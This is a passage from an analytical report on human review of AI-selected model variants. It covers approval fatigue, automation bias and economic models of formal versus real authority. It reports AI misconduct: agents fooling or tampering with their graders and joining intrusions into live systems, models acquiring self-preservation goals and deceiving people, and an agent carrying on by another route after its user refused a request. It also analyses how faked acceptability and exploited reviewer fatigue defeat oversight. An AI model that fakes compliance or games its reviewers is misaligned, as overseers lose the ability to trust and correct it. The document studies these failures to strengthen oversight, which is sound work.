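For a lenient reviewer who never rejects a compliant variant, f is zero and the condition becomes qπ > c, meaning that the catch rate times the penalty must exceed what a variant loses by complying (author's derivation).

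With c = 0.10 and final rejections, the reviewer has to catch more than one in ten self-directed variants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, but only 5 percent late in long sessions. The higher rate would be enough if the penalty were above 0.74, but the lower rate would not be enough at any penalty. Over 12 monthly rounds with final rejections, the ratio of compliant to self-directed variants would rise by 63 percent at the higher rate, fall by 48 percent at the lower rate, and fall by 72 percent with automatic approval (author's calculations).

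The reviewer with the 5 percent catch rate therefore gives effective approval, but the self-directed type still takes over, only more slowly.

If compliance is a greater disadvantage, the reviewer has to catch far more score-pursuing variants. In the invented example, with c at 0.56, the reviewer would have to reject more than half of the 100 on the shortlist, which matches the earlier finding that it takes 56 rejections to bring their share back to 10 percent. A reviewer who makes only 15 rejections catches at most 15 percent of them.

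If a reviewer rejects about 15 variants every month, whatever is on the shortlist, their catch rate falls as the bad disposition becomes more common. With c = 0.10, 15 perfectly chosen rejections keep the disposition from spreading only while fewer than 150 of the 500 variants have it. Above 150, the catch rate drops below 10 percent and the disposition spreads despite the rejections (author's calculation). The same habit can therefore work for years and then fail, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

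Random rejection never favours compliance. If the reviewer rejects both types at the same rate, q equals f and the condition becomes πq > 1, which is impossible because neither π nor q can exceed 1. Both types shrink in the same proportion, so the compliant type still leaves only 1 − c times as many copies as the self-directed one. This is true whether the reviewer randomly rejects 3 percent of the shortlist or half of it (author's derivation).

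*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves a similar result for a procedure that draws several answers from one model and keeps the one with the highest score. This selection increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, and reduces it if they are less often misaligned. In either case, drawing more answers never weakens the effect. If the score is unrelated to misalignment, the selection should make little difference.

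Their experiments also give reason not to credit every change to selection. They tested seven training methods of this family on 108 models they had deliberately made to misbehave. Training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and increased sycophancy. But much of the reduction also appeared when they trained models on the models' own answers without selecting among them. For the hypothetical developer, a disposition could therefore become rarer after retraining even if the reviewer's rejections did not contribute to the change.

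### Selection for looking acceptable

The catch rate drops out entirely when the rival is display. Compliance beats display if

fπ < (c_D − c) / (1 − c)

which contains only the false rejection rate, the penalty and the two costs. For a lenient reviewer f is zero, so the only question is whether faking costs more than complying. If faking is cheaper, display wins however many openly self-directed variants the reviewer catches (author's derivation). A better catch rate then mostly removes the competitors of the variants that fake.

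Leniency does have the advantage of limiting false rejections. With Lo and Zhao's costs and final rejections, compliance stays ahead of display as long as the false rejection rate is below 5.6 percent. If 400 of the 500 shortlisted variants are compliant and all 15 rejections are mistakes, the rate is only 3.75 percent (author's calculation).

This complicates giving the reviewer a larger share of the selection. In the split considered earlier, the selecting AI sends 2,400 variants and the reviewer keeps about 500. If nearly all of the 2,400 are compliant, each has about a 21 percent chance of getting through, so a variant that could guarantee its place by faking would gain a large advantage. With c = 0.10, display would win unless it reduced the variant's copies by more than 81 percent (author's calculation). Rejecting a good variant for lack of space affects the balance between the two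 types in the same way as rejecting it by mistake. A strict reviewer therefore needs to be much better at recognising fakes than a lenient one.

The severity of this problem depends on the assumption that display always works, which favours the fakers. Suppose the reviewer in Lo and Zhao's example, who has a 10 percent error rate and whose rejections are final, also exposes some display variants. Exposing about 5 percent of them is enough to give compliance the advantage again (author's calculation). This is encouraging, but it holds only while the exposed variants are a fair sample of all display variants. If some fakes are easier to recognise, rejections leave the harder ones behind, and the exposure rate falls over time.

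AI systems have already behaved in ways that resemble display and escape. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Some 700 of these agents joined in breaking into live systems at Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models. Brennan and colleagues add that the investigators documented refusals and restraint, and that the episode doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. It therefore isn't evidence that selection produced that behaviour.

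*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies a population in which looking good carries no extra penalty. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how well it scores on an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies, while true value has no direct effect on copying. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

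When test scores were unrelated to true value, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25 percent at the start to about 35 percent in the final population. As the correlation rose to 1, the final share fell to zero. Selecting more aggressively for high scores left the final share between 19 and 21 percent and mostly made the population reach it sooner. A developer can't make up for a test that is a poor guide to value by being stricter about the results.

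In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When 10 percent of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final deceptive share was about 32 percent. Some of that increase may come from the neutral cluster, which can also produce beliefs that score well and do harm. With random mutations added, only the combination of an improving evaluator and a changing test reduced deception significantly without lowering test scores. The simulation has a single author, and its "beliefs" are pairs of random numbers, so it supports the reasoning about proxies but is weak evidence of how common deception would be among real models.

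### When control ends

Lo and Zhao also ask what happens to compliance after people stop controlling which systems replicate. When approval is only nominal, people have in effect given up that control, even though someone still signs.

According to Lo and Zhao's Proposition 8, the type that wins in the long run depends on how people treat AI systems after control ends. Earlier control affects only the starting point. If people help aligned and self-directed systems equally often and offer no rewards, the aligned type's good behaviour leaves it at a disadvantage in every generation. With a penalty of 0.05 per generation, its numbers relative to the self-directed type shrink over 50 generations by a factor of 0.95⁵⁰, to about 8 percent of the starting ratio. A population that was 90 percent aligned would end up 41 percent aligned. Lo and Zhao treat 50 AI generations as one human generation,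 but a developer that selects every month would complete 50 rounds in a little over four years (author's calculations).

The decline can be much slower if people still favour aligned systems to some extent. In simulations of three such cases, the average share of aligned behaviour was still at least 0.87 during the first human generation after control ended, although the long-run values were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The median time to approach those values was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations. A developer who measured the models' behaviour soon after the reviewer stopped mattering might find almost nothing wrong.

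Display can also spread slowly when its advantage is small. With Lo and Zhao's example costs, a 10 percent error rate and final rejections, display variants that start at one for every 1,000 compliant ones would need 143 monthly rounds, or about 12 years, to become as common as the compliant ones (author's calculation). In the invented example with c at 0.56, by contrast, the score-pursuing variants went from 10 percent to a majority in three rounds. The time a developer has to notice the problem depends mainly on how strongly the selecting AI's scores favour the bad disposition.

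In these results, a variant's type is fixed, so no variant learns. In the companion model by Brennan and colleagues, agents learn from what their environment rewards, and good conduct lasts longer. The more experience an agent has in an environment where people reward good conduct, the more training on task success alone it takes to reverse what it learned. However, an agent with a limited memory loses part of this protection, and violations can appear before an agent's prevailing disposition changes.

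Penalties also require people who can judge AI systems without relying on AI. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao model this as a choice between keeping up independent skills, which is always a burden, and depending on AI, which is disastrous only when the AI fails. Selection among humans then favours a share of independence equal to the probability of a failure divided by the size of that burden, up to a maximum of 1. The penalty people can impose is proportional to this share. As AI failures become rarer, people keep fewer independent skills, and the penalty shrinks towards zero without anyone deciding to give up control.

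The paper's example assigns a disadvantage of 0.3 to independence and 0.2 to compliance, and assumes that fully independent people could impose a penalty of 0.5. Even if people never misjudge a system, compliance beats self-direction only if the share of independence is above 40 percent. This requires a probability of more than 12 percent that the AI fails at least once per human generation. Reaching that probability takes 13 AI generations per human generation if the AI fails in 1 percent of its own generations, and 64 if it fails in 0.2 percent.

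These numbers don't carry over to the hypothetical developer, because a company doesn't choose its staff by natural selection over human generations, but the incentive does. The developer pays every month for a reviewer who can assess variants without the selecting AI's help, and benefits only in the months when the selecting AI is wrong. The more reliable the selecting AI has been, the harder that expense is to justify.

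## Why an under-informed reviewer approves, and what a veto is worth

When examining a proposal takes hours and most proposals are good, a reviewer's best choice can be to sign recommendations without examining them, so a reviewer who does this may be neither lazy nor biased. Economists explained this behavior long before AI systems made proposals. Their explanation doesn't depend on people's tendency to defer to machines, though that tendency can make the problem worse.

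### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose. Real authority depends on who has the information.

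In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose among projects that look alike until someone studies them. The principal's best project would earn her B. The agent's favourite would earn her αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how close his interests are to hers. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and he does with probability e. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her payoff is

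EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first term covers cases where she is informed and picks her best project. The second covers cases where only the agent is informed and she accepts his proposal.

Doing nothing is worth zero to the principal, so if she is uninformed, she accepts the agent's proposal whenever α is above zero. She wouldn't pick a project blindly herself, because at least one project would do her serious harm, but the model assumes the agent's favourite never would.

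### What 25 examinations add

If a proper examination takes four hours, the hypothetical reviewer can examine 25 of the 500 recommended variants in 100 hours, so E is 0.05. Suppose the selecting AI always knows which variants it prefers, so e is 1. If the reviewer approves every unexamined variant, the payoff is 0.05B + 0.95 × 0.9B, or 0.905B, when α is 0.9, and 0.525B when α is 0.5. Refusing them all would leave 0.05B in both cases. Even a reviewer who expects only half the possible value from the AI's proposals therefore gets about ten times the payoff by approving them (author's calculations).

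Examining one more variant takes four hours and replaces αB with B. The gain is 0.1B when α is 0.9 and 0.5B when α is 0.5, so a reviewer who trusts the AI has less reason to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows a similar logic in recommending that developers use data on agents' performance to decide when they can relax approval requirements.

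But a reviewer can't learn α from variants that nobody examined. Even if 25 randomly chosen variants all turn out to be acceptable, as many as 11 percent of the shortlist could still be bad (author's calculation, at 95 percent confidence).

The formula also overstates what this reviewer can do, because an informed principal can replace the agent's project with her own, while the reviewer can only reject it. A veto is useful only if some proposals are harmful. If every variant on the shortlist is better than nothing, refusing one never helps, and the payoff is αB however many the reviewer examines (author's derivation).

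Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, model a case closer to a sign-off, in which the agent finds an idea and the principal can investigate it before accepting or rejecting it. Without further information, she accepts, because the average idea is worth having. Learning an idea's value lets her reject it if it is bad, so the information is worth the expected loss she avoids.

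Suppose again that 5 of the 500 variants are dangerous, and count the benefit of an acceptable variant as 1. Approving a variant unread does more good than harm on average as long as a dangerous one does less than 99 units of harm. If a dangerous variant does 50 units of harm, each unread approval has an expected net benefit of 0.49, and each examination prevents an expected loss of 0.5. The 25 examinations then prevent an expected 12.5 units of harm, while the 475 unread approvals let through an expected 237.5. If a dangerous variant does 200 units of harm, the reviewer should refuse everything they haven't examined (author's calculations).

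The reviewer's 15 rejections are hard to reconcile with approving the other 475 variants unread. If the 25 variants examined were chosen at random and 15 were bad, about 285 of the other 475 are probably bad too. Approving those unread makes sense only if a bad variant does less than two thirds as much harm as an acceptable one does good (author's calculations). If bad variants do more harm than that, the approvals were reasonable only if the reviewer had some way of picking out suspicious variants to examine.

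Even when approving is rational, the review behind it can be too weak to stop a bad disposition from spreading. A reviewer who examines 25 variants at random catches at most about 5 percent of the bad ones. In the earlier model, where complying reduced a variant's copies by 10 percent, the reviewer had to catch more than 10 percent to stop the spread, which would take more than 50 examinations and 200 hours (author's calculation). The payoff formula covers a single decision, so it leaves out what the approved variants pass on to later generations.

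### When the reviewer doesn't bear the loss

Aghion and Tirole's principal bears the consequences of her own decisions. The hypothetical reviewer is an employee who examines the variants, but the developer and its users suffer most of the harm from a bad one.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker in this position, who chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. The worker weighs their own effort against their own stake in success, which is usually smaller than the institution's. In this model, a fully rational worker who knows how reliable the AI is can still check less than the institution would want.

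In their equations, the gain from starting to check is proportional to how often the AI is wrong. If its error rate falls from 35 to 5 percent, a worker has to be seven times as good at detecting errors for checking to stay worthwhile (author's calculation, using their simplest detection formula). Better AI can also lower the quality of the final work, because people who are poor at checking hand over tasks they used to do themselves.

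Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone got 17 completely right, the AI alone 14, and the clinician with the AI's output 15, in about a third less time (counts calculated here from the published rates). The model predicts this pattern for a weak checker, but the differences are only two or three cases. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate their parameters, not as a test of the theory.

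Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), give better evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. Participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. If low effort were a fixed trait of reviewers, neither change should have mattered. The book also notes that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates AI agents that work on long tasks.

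### How a principal loses control, and what she gets in return

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions under which a subordinate gains real authority while the superior keeps formal authority. The most relevant one for the hypothetical reviewer is overload. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, so she is informed less often and has to accept more of their proposals.

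Urgency has a similar effect, because a project earns nothing while it is being checked. Suppose that checking takes a month on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. Delaying a product to check it is then worthwhile only if the product will be useful for more than nine months when α is 0.9, or more than one month when α is 0.5 (author's calculation, without discounting), so a developer that replaces its models every month would rarely wait.

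Splitting authority among several principals has a less certain effect on control. If they share the profits equally, each may leave the checking to the others. If they want different things, each has more reason to investigate and perhaps to veto, but the agent may also be able to play them off against one another.

The principal loses control but gets more initiative from the agent. The agent puts in effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − E)b, where E is the principal's chance of being informed and b is the agent's private benefit from having his favourite project chosen. If E rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the agent's reward for effort falls from 0.95b to 0.5b (author's calculation). Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisation is always overloaded, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere.

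Orzach and Quist argue that interference doesn't always discourage people. Apple's designers said Steve Jobs's constant intervention motivated them, although he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. In Orzach and Quist's model, checking motivates the agent when the agent's and principal's interests are close and the principal's information also protects the agent from bad ideas.

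Neither effect matters much for a selecting AI with fixed settings, which scores 10,000 variants just as thoroughly whether or not anyone reads the results. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, note that AI systems have no significant effort costs beyond the cost of developing them. A developer that overloads its reviewer therefore loses control without gaining any initiative from the AI.

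In the model by Athey and colleagues, a person and an AI both look for the best project, and the person tries less hard as the AI gets better. Suppose the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time and its choice is worth half as much to the person as their own favourite. Under the simplest assumption about how burdensome effort is, the person learns the answer with probability 0.55 if they have the final say, but only 0.10 if the AI does (author's calculation). By the same reasoning, a reviewer who finds that their answers change nothing will probably stop looking.

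### Making approval depend on disclosure

An uninformed principal is powerless in the basic model because she would rather have any project the agent might propose than none. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote by adding a project that would appeal to the agent but cost the principal money. She can't identify it, but she can refuse to approve anything until the agent discloses information that rules it out. Her formal authority then gives her some control even though she has investigated nothing.

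This requires the agent's information to be "hard", meaning that the principal can verify it without effort or expense. A selecting AI's statement that a variant is safe doesn't qualify, but a test that the reviewer can easily rerun comes close. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly considers human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation.

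The threat to refuse must also be credible. If 1 percent of variants are dangerous and each of those causes 50 units of harm, an unread variant is still worth approving on average, so refusing it would go against the reviewer's interest. But if it is easy to prove that a good variant is safe, those without proof are increasingly likely to be dangerous. Once more than about 2 percent of them are, refusing them is the better choice (author's calculation).

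An agent also has reasons to disclose as little as possible. In an extension of the model, he can give the principal information that makes her investigation easier. Under her formal authority, this benefits him only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of his private benefit that he keeps when she gets her favourite project. An agent who is always informed (e = 1) therefore prefers to keep her uninformed unless her favourite project is as good for him as his own. So a reviewer who relies on disclosure has to specify in advance what the proposer must show.

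### What happens after a refusal

So far, the only consequence of refusal has been losing the variant. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes a case where refusal also brings a fallback into effect. A public body proposes a budget, and voters can accept or refuse it but can't propose another. If they refuse, a fallback set in advance by law takes effect. The worse that fallback is for the voters, the more the proposer can get them to accept.

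Suppose a reviewer's ideal outcome is 0, a proposer's is 6, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. Without a veto, the outcome would be 6. If refusal leaves things at 4, the reviewer turns down anything above 4, so the outcome is 4 and the veto has brought it 2 closer to the reviewer's ideal. If refusal leaves things at 10, the reviewer accepts 6 because 10 is worse, so the veto makes no difference (author's calculation).

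Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for the new one, although by standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a worthwhile new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's value. They also warn that cutting every public programme to zero until legislators renew it could strengthen the agencies, because there are some programmes legislators can't let lapse. This warning is relevant to any review design that treats a lack of response as refusal.

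The model makes strong assumptions, including a single vote and a proposer who knows what the voters want. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Lupia (1992) relaxed some of this structure by studying voters who know the fallback better than the proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants. In his model, putting a proposal on the ballot has a cost, and voters may hear credible endorsements. A selecting AI can add a variant to its shortlist at almost no cost, so the reviewer learns little from seeing it there.

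Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that a proposer who can keep making new proposals to a legislature gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, if preferences meet a condition that holds in many settings. This result doesn't extend to a single reviewer with a veto, who can always keep the fallback by refusing every proposal. A review board that decides by majority may lack this protection.

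### The shortlist and the release deadline

A reviewer who rejects one variant out of 500 still has 499 and so loses almost nothing. Rejecting the whole shortlist means continuing with last month's models. Suppose the reviewer values those at 60 and the best possible shortlist at 100. They will then approve any shortlist worth more than 60. If rejecting it also means missing a release date, a loss of 40, they will approve anything worth more than 20 (author's calculation from invented values). The deadline lowers their standard by 40 points, even though their judgement is as good as before.

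The selecting AI also decides which 500 of the 10,000 variants the reviewer sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. When the reviewer must approve or refuse the whole batch, the only alternative to the AI's shortlist is whatever happens after a refusal.

Even a reviewer who has examined everything may approve a dangerous variant if blocking it would cause a larger loss. If the variant would do 50 units of harm and blocking it would delay a release, causing a loss of 60, a reviewer who weighs the two will knowingly approve it. An examination is worth the probability of danger multiplied by the difference between the harm and the loss from refusal. If the probability is 1 percent, that is 0.5 units when refusal causes no loss, 0.2 when the loss is 30,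 and nothing when the loss is 50 or more, however much time or evidence the reviewer has (author's calculations).

A release deadline therefore shortens the time for examination and increases the loss from a refusal. A developer that has other work for its chips, as OpenAI apparently did when it restricted its Astra models, loses less by refusing.

### Whether an AI proposer fits these models

Economists usually assume that agents have their own interests. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has none and only optimises the objective that people configure. It concludes that the gap between formal authority and actual control remains, but moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. At the hypothetical developer, that would be the people who write the scoring rule.

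This objection affects only some of the results. The private benefit b does not appear in the principal's payoff, which depends on how good the proposals are for her and how often each side is informed. Approving an AI's proposals unread can therefore be rational even if the AI wants nothing. The AI's scores need only differ somewhat from what the reviewer values, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues is routine and largely unavoidable.

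The take-it-or-leave-it example doesn't need a calculating proposer either. Suppose the AI always recommends 6 because its scoring rule ranks 6 highest. If the fallback is 4, the reviewer refuses and gets 4, and if it is 10, they accept 6. These are the same outcomes as with a proposer who studies the reviewer's preferences (author's derivation). A proposer that wanted the largest number it could get, however, would benefit from knowing exactly how much the reviewer would tolerate.

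The results about the agent's own conduct depend on the agent having something to gain. An AI that gains nothing from approval has no reason to hide anything, or to disclose more when the reviewer threatens to refuse. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* describes an intermediate case, in which a system behaves strategically in a weak sense because it pursues its stated reward even where this reduces value for people. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and cites recent evidence that language-model agents acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and are willing to deceive people. A selecting AI like this could have a private benefit in the economists' sense.

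A developer could also give the selecting AI a private benefit by accident. If the developer trains the AI to get as many recommendations approved as possible, approval itself becomes the benefit. A reviewer who examines more variants will reject more recommendations, so the training would reward the AI for making its recommendations harder to examine.

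## What reviewers do under volume and with reliable recommendations

Approving recommendations without reading them can be a reasonable choice, but most review processes assume that the reviewer looks at each one. The best measurements of how well people review each recommendation come from software development, where AI agents prompt their users for permission many times a day.

### One dangerous command per session

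Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic tested how well people review these requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and giving them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

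The 13.6 percent catch rate used earlier comes from this study, in which 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way (author's calculation). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Some of the decline that looks like fatigue may come from testers who approve everything immediately and therefore get through more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers, not between the same testers early and late.

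In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93 percent, but the two figures may cover different users and commands, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Like the hypothetical reviewer's 97 percent, these rates alone don't show how carefully people check each prompt.

Comparing refusals of dangerous commands with refusals of ordinary ones is more informative. Testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, about four and a half times the 3 percent of ordinary commands that users refused, so some people do notice the difference. After 50 prompts, the testers' rate was 5 percent, barely above the users' 3 percent (author's comparison, across two different groups). If the two rates were equal, the refusals would be no better than random rejection.

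Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 problem reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, an action had gone through on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

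Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans are probably rarer than commands, and users have opinions about them. However, rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers did poorly. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. In its earlier article, Anthropic concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

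A smaller experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 participants decided action by action what an agent could do, and each saw seven actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. They approved 96 of these 238 actions and refused the rest, about 60 percent. The difference from 13.6 percent is too large to be chance. Participants may have stayed alert because each saw seven bad requests, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one. The type of action and the length of the session may also have mattered. Nobody can therefore apply a human catch rate from one setting to another.

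### Code review at three times the volume

Code review is closer to the hypothetical reviewer's job than answering permission prompts, which takes seconds, because an employee examines a substantial piece of work before the company adopts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers code review at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

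The company reached its target after ten months. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers reviewing them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 percent, while the share that a reviewer approved without comment stayed at about half.

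These are shares of a much larger total. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold (author's calculations, assuming the same starting period for all figures). The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work went to silent approval or to automated reviewers.

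If the hypothetical reviewer behaves like this, they would still properly examine only 25 variants if the shortlist grew from 500 recommended variants to 1,500, and the share properly examined would fall from 5 to 1.7 percent (author's calculation).

The company's measures of quality did not get worse, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. This could mean that the lost reviews had not been catching much, but He and colleagues warn that their measures are coarse and miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They studied one company, which had chosen to invest heavily in AI, and nobody assigned developers to AI tools at random.

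Their results also suggest that reviewers do not simply approve AI work without checking it. After adjustment for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The decline in scrutiny appeared in the total across all pull requests, whose volume had grown beyond what reviewers could handle.

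### Fatigue or earned trust

Approval fatigue is when people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is hard to tell apart from justified trust, because in both cases people approve more and put less effort into reviewing.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tried to distinguish habituation from learned trust in human reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, they approved more and wrote 28 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Larger rises in approval tended to go with larger falls in commenting. The study argues that habituation is the better explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting just as closely.

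That argument is not conclusive. Someone who has learned that an agent is reliable has good reason to inspect its work less, and according to the study, some of the reduction may be rational. Reviewers may also write fewer comments because they find fewer faults. For selection, though, the reason matters less than the result, because reviewers who skip the test logs will miss the same dangerous variant whether they are tired or trust the agent.

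People also approve because they want to get on with their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect this wish, habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit they had tried to set. Refusing may seem pointless after an experience like that.

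*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An attacker could exploit fatigue by controlling the order of the queue, without flooding the reviewer with requests. If people catch 17 percent of dangerous items early in a session and 5 percent late, moving a dangerous item from early in the session to late cuts its risk of detection by more than two thirds (author's calculation). At the hypothetical developer, the selecting AI ranks the variants, so if the queue were sorted by rank, the AI's scores would determine how alert the reviewer is for each one.

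### Automation bias, weak and strong

Fatigue can affect anyone who does repetitive work. Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence themselves, even on the first item of the day.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a classic 1992 experiment on errors of commission. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake.

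The hypothetical reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a dangerous variant because the selecting AI recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a defect in a variant's records because no automated test flagged it.

Researchers disagree about how automation bias relates to complacency, people's tendency to detect fewer malfunctions when a system is automated than when they control it by hand. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the two terms interchangeably. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, which overlaps with complacency, a person follows the system without consulting available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person follows the system despite having seen the contrary evidence.

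A reviewer shows the weak form of automation bias by never opening the log that shows a variant cheating on a test, and the strong form by opening the log, seeing the cheating and approving the variant because its score is high. If the reviewer has no practical access to the log, or too much work to have time to read it, Jovchevski and colleagues don't count the mistake as automation bias. A developer that allows 12 minutes for a review that takes four hours therefore can't blame most of the resulting errors on the reviewer's psychology.

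They illustrate the weak form with an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong computer advice increased errors of omission by 33.3 percent and errors of commission by 65.8 percent compared with no advice. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

Evidence for the strong form comes from a study of 28 pathology experts, who first made their own estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimates. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's. The switch improved the result in 29 cases and made it worse in 38, or about 7 percent of all 560. Harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

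More time for each variant should therefore help most against the weak form. An expert who reaches the right answer and then abandons it needs a reason to trust their own judgement, which extra time doesn't necessarily provide.

The pathology study did not control for confidence, so some of these experts may have deferred because they were unsure, which can be rational. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's performance justifies, however unsure the person is. They also cite a game in which participants chose whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who had judged the other player very likely to betray them, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent cooperated when given advice to do so that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

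### The effect of an AI label on teachers

A larger experiment found a more limited effect of the AI label. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers could also see which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, making the proposal too harsh, and 2 for the others, making it too lenient. Each teacher was randomly told that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade, and then gave their own.

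When the proposal was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labeled as an AI's. This difference is about 14 percent of the error with the colleague label. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and location, it was 0.30 points, or 22 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the proposal was too lenient, the average errors were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 points with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

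The proposed grade seems to have mattered more than its source. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by 3 points. On average, the teachers removed only 36 to 54 percent of that error (author's calculation), even though they had the correct answer in front of them. Every group in the experiment saw a proposed grade, so some of the remaining error may reflect how teachers would grade without one.

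The direction of the error matters for selection decisions because a shortlist contains only favourable verdicts. The only mistakes a reviewer can correct on it are lenient ones, for which the AI label made no detectable difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because the confidence interval for lenient grades includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. The reviewer never sees the selecting AI's harsh mistakes, which are among the 9,500 variants the AI dropped.

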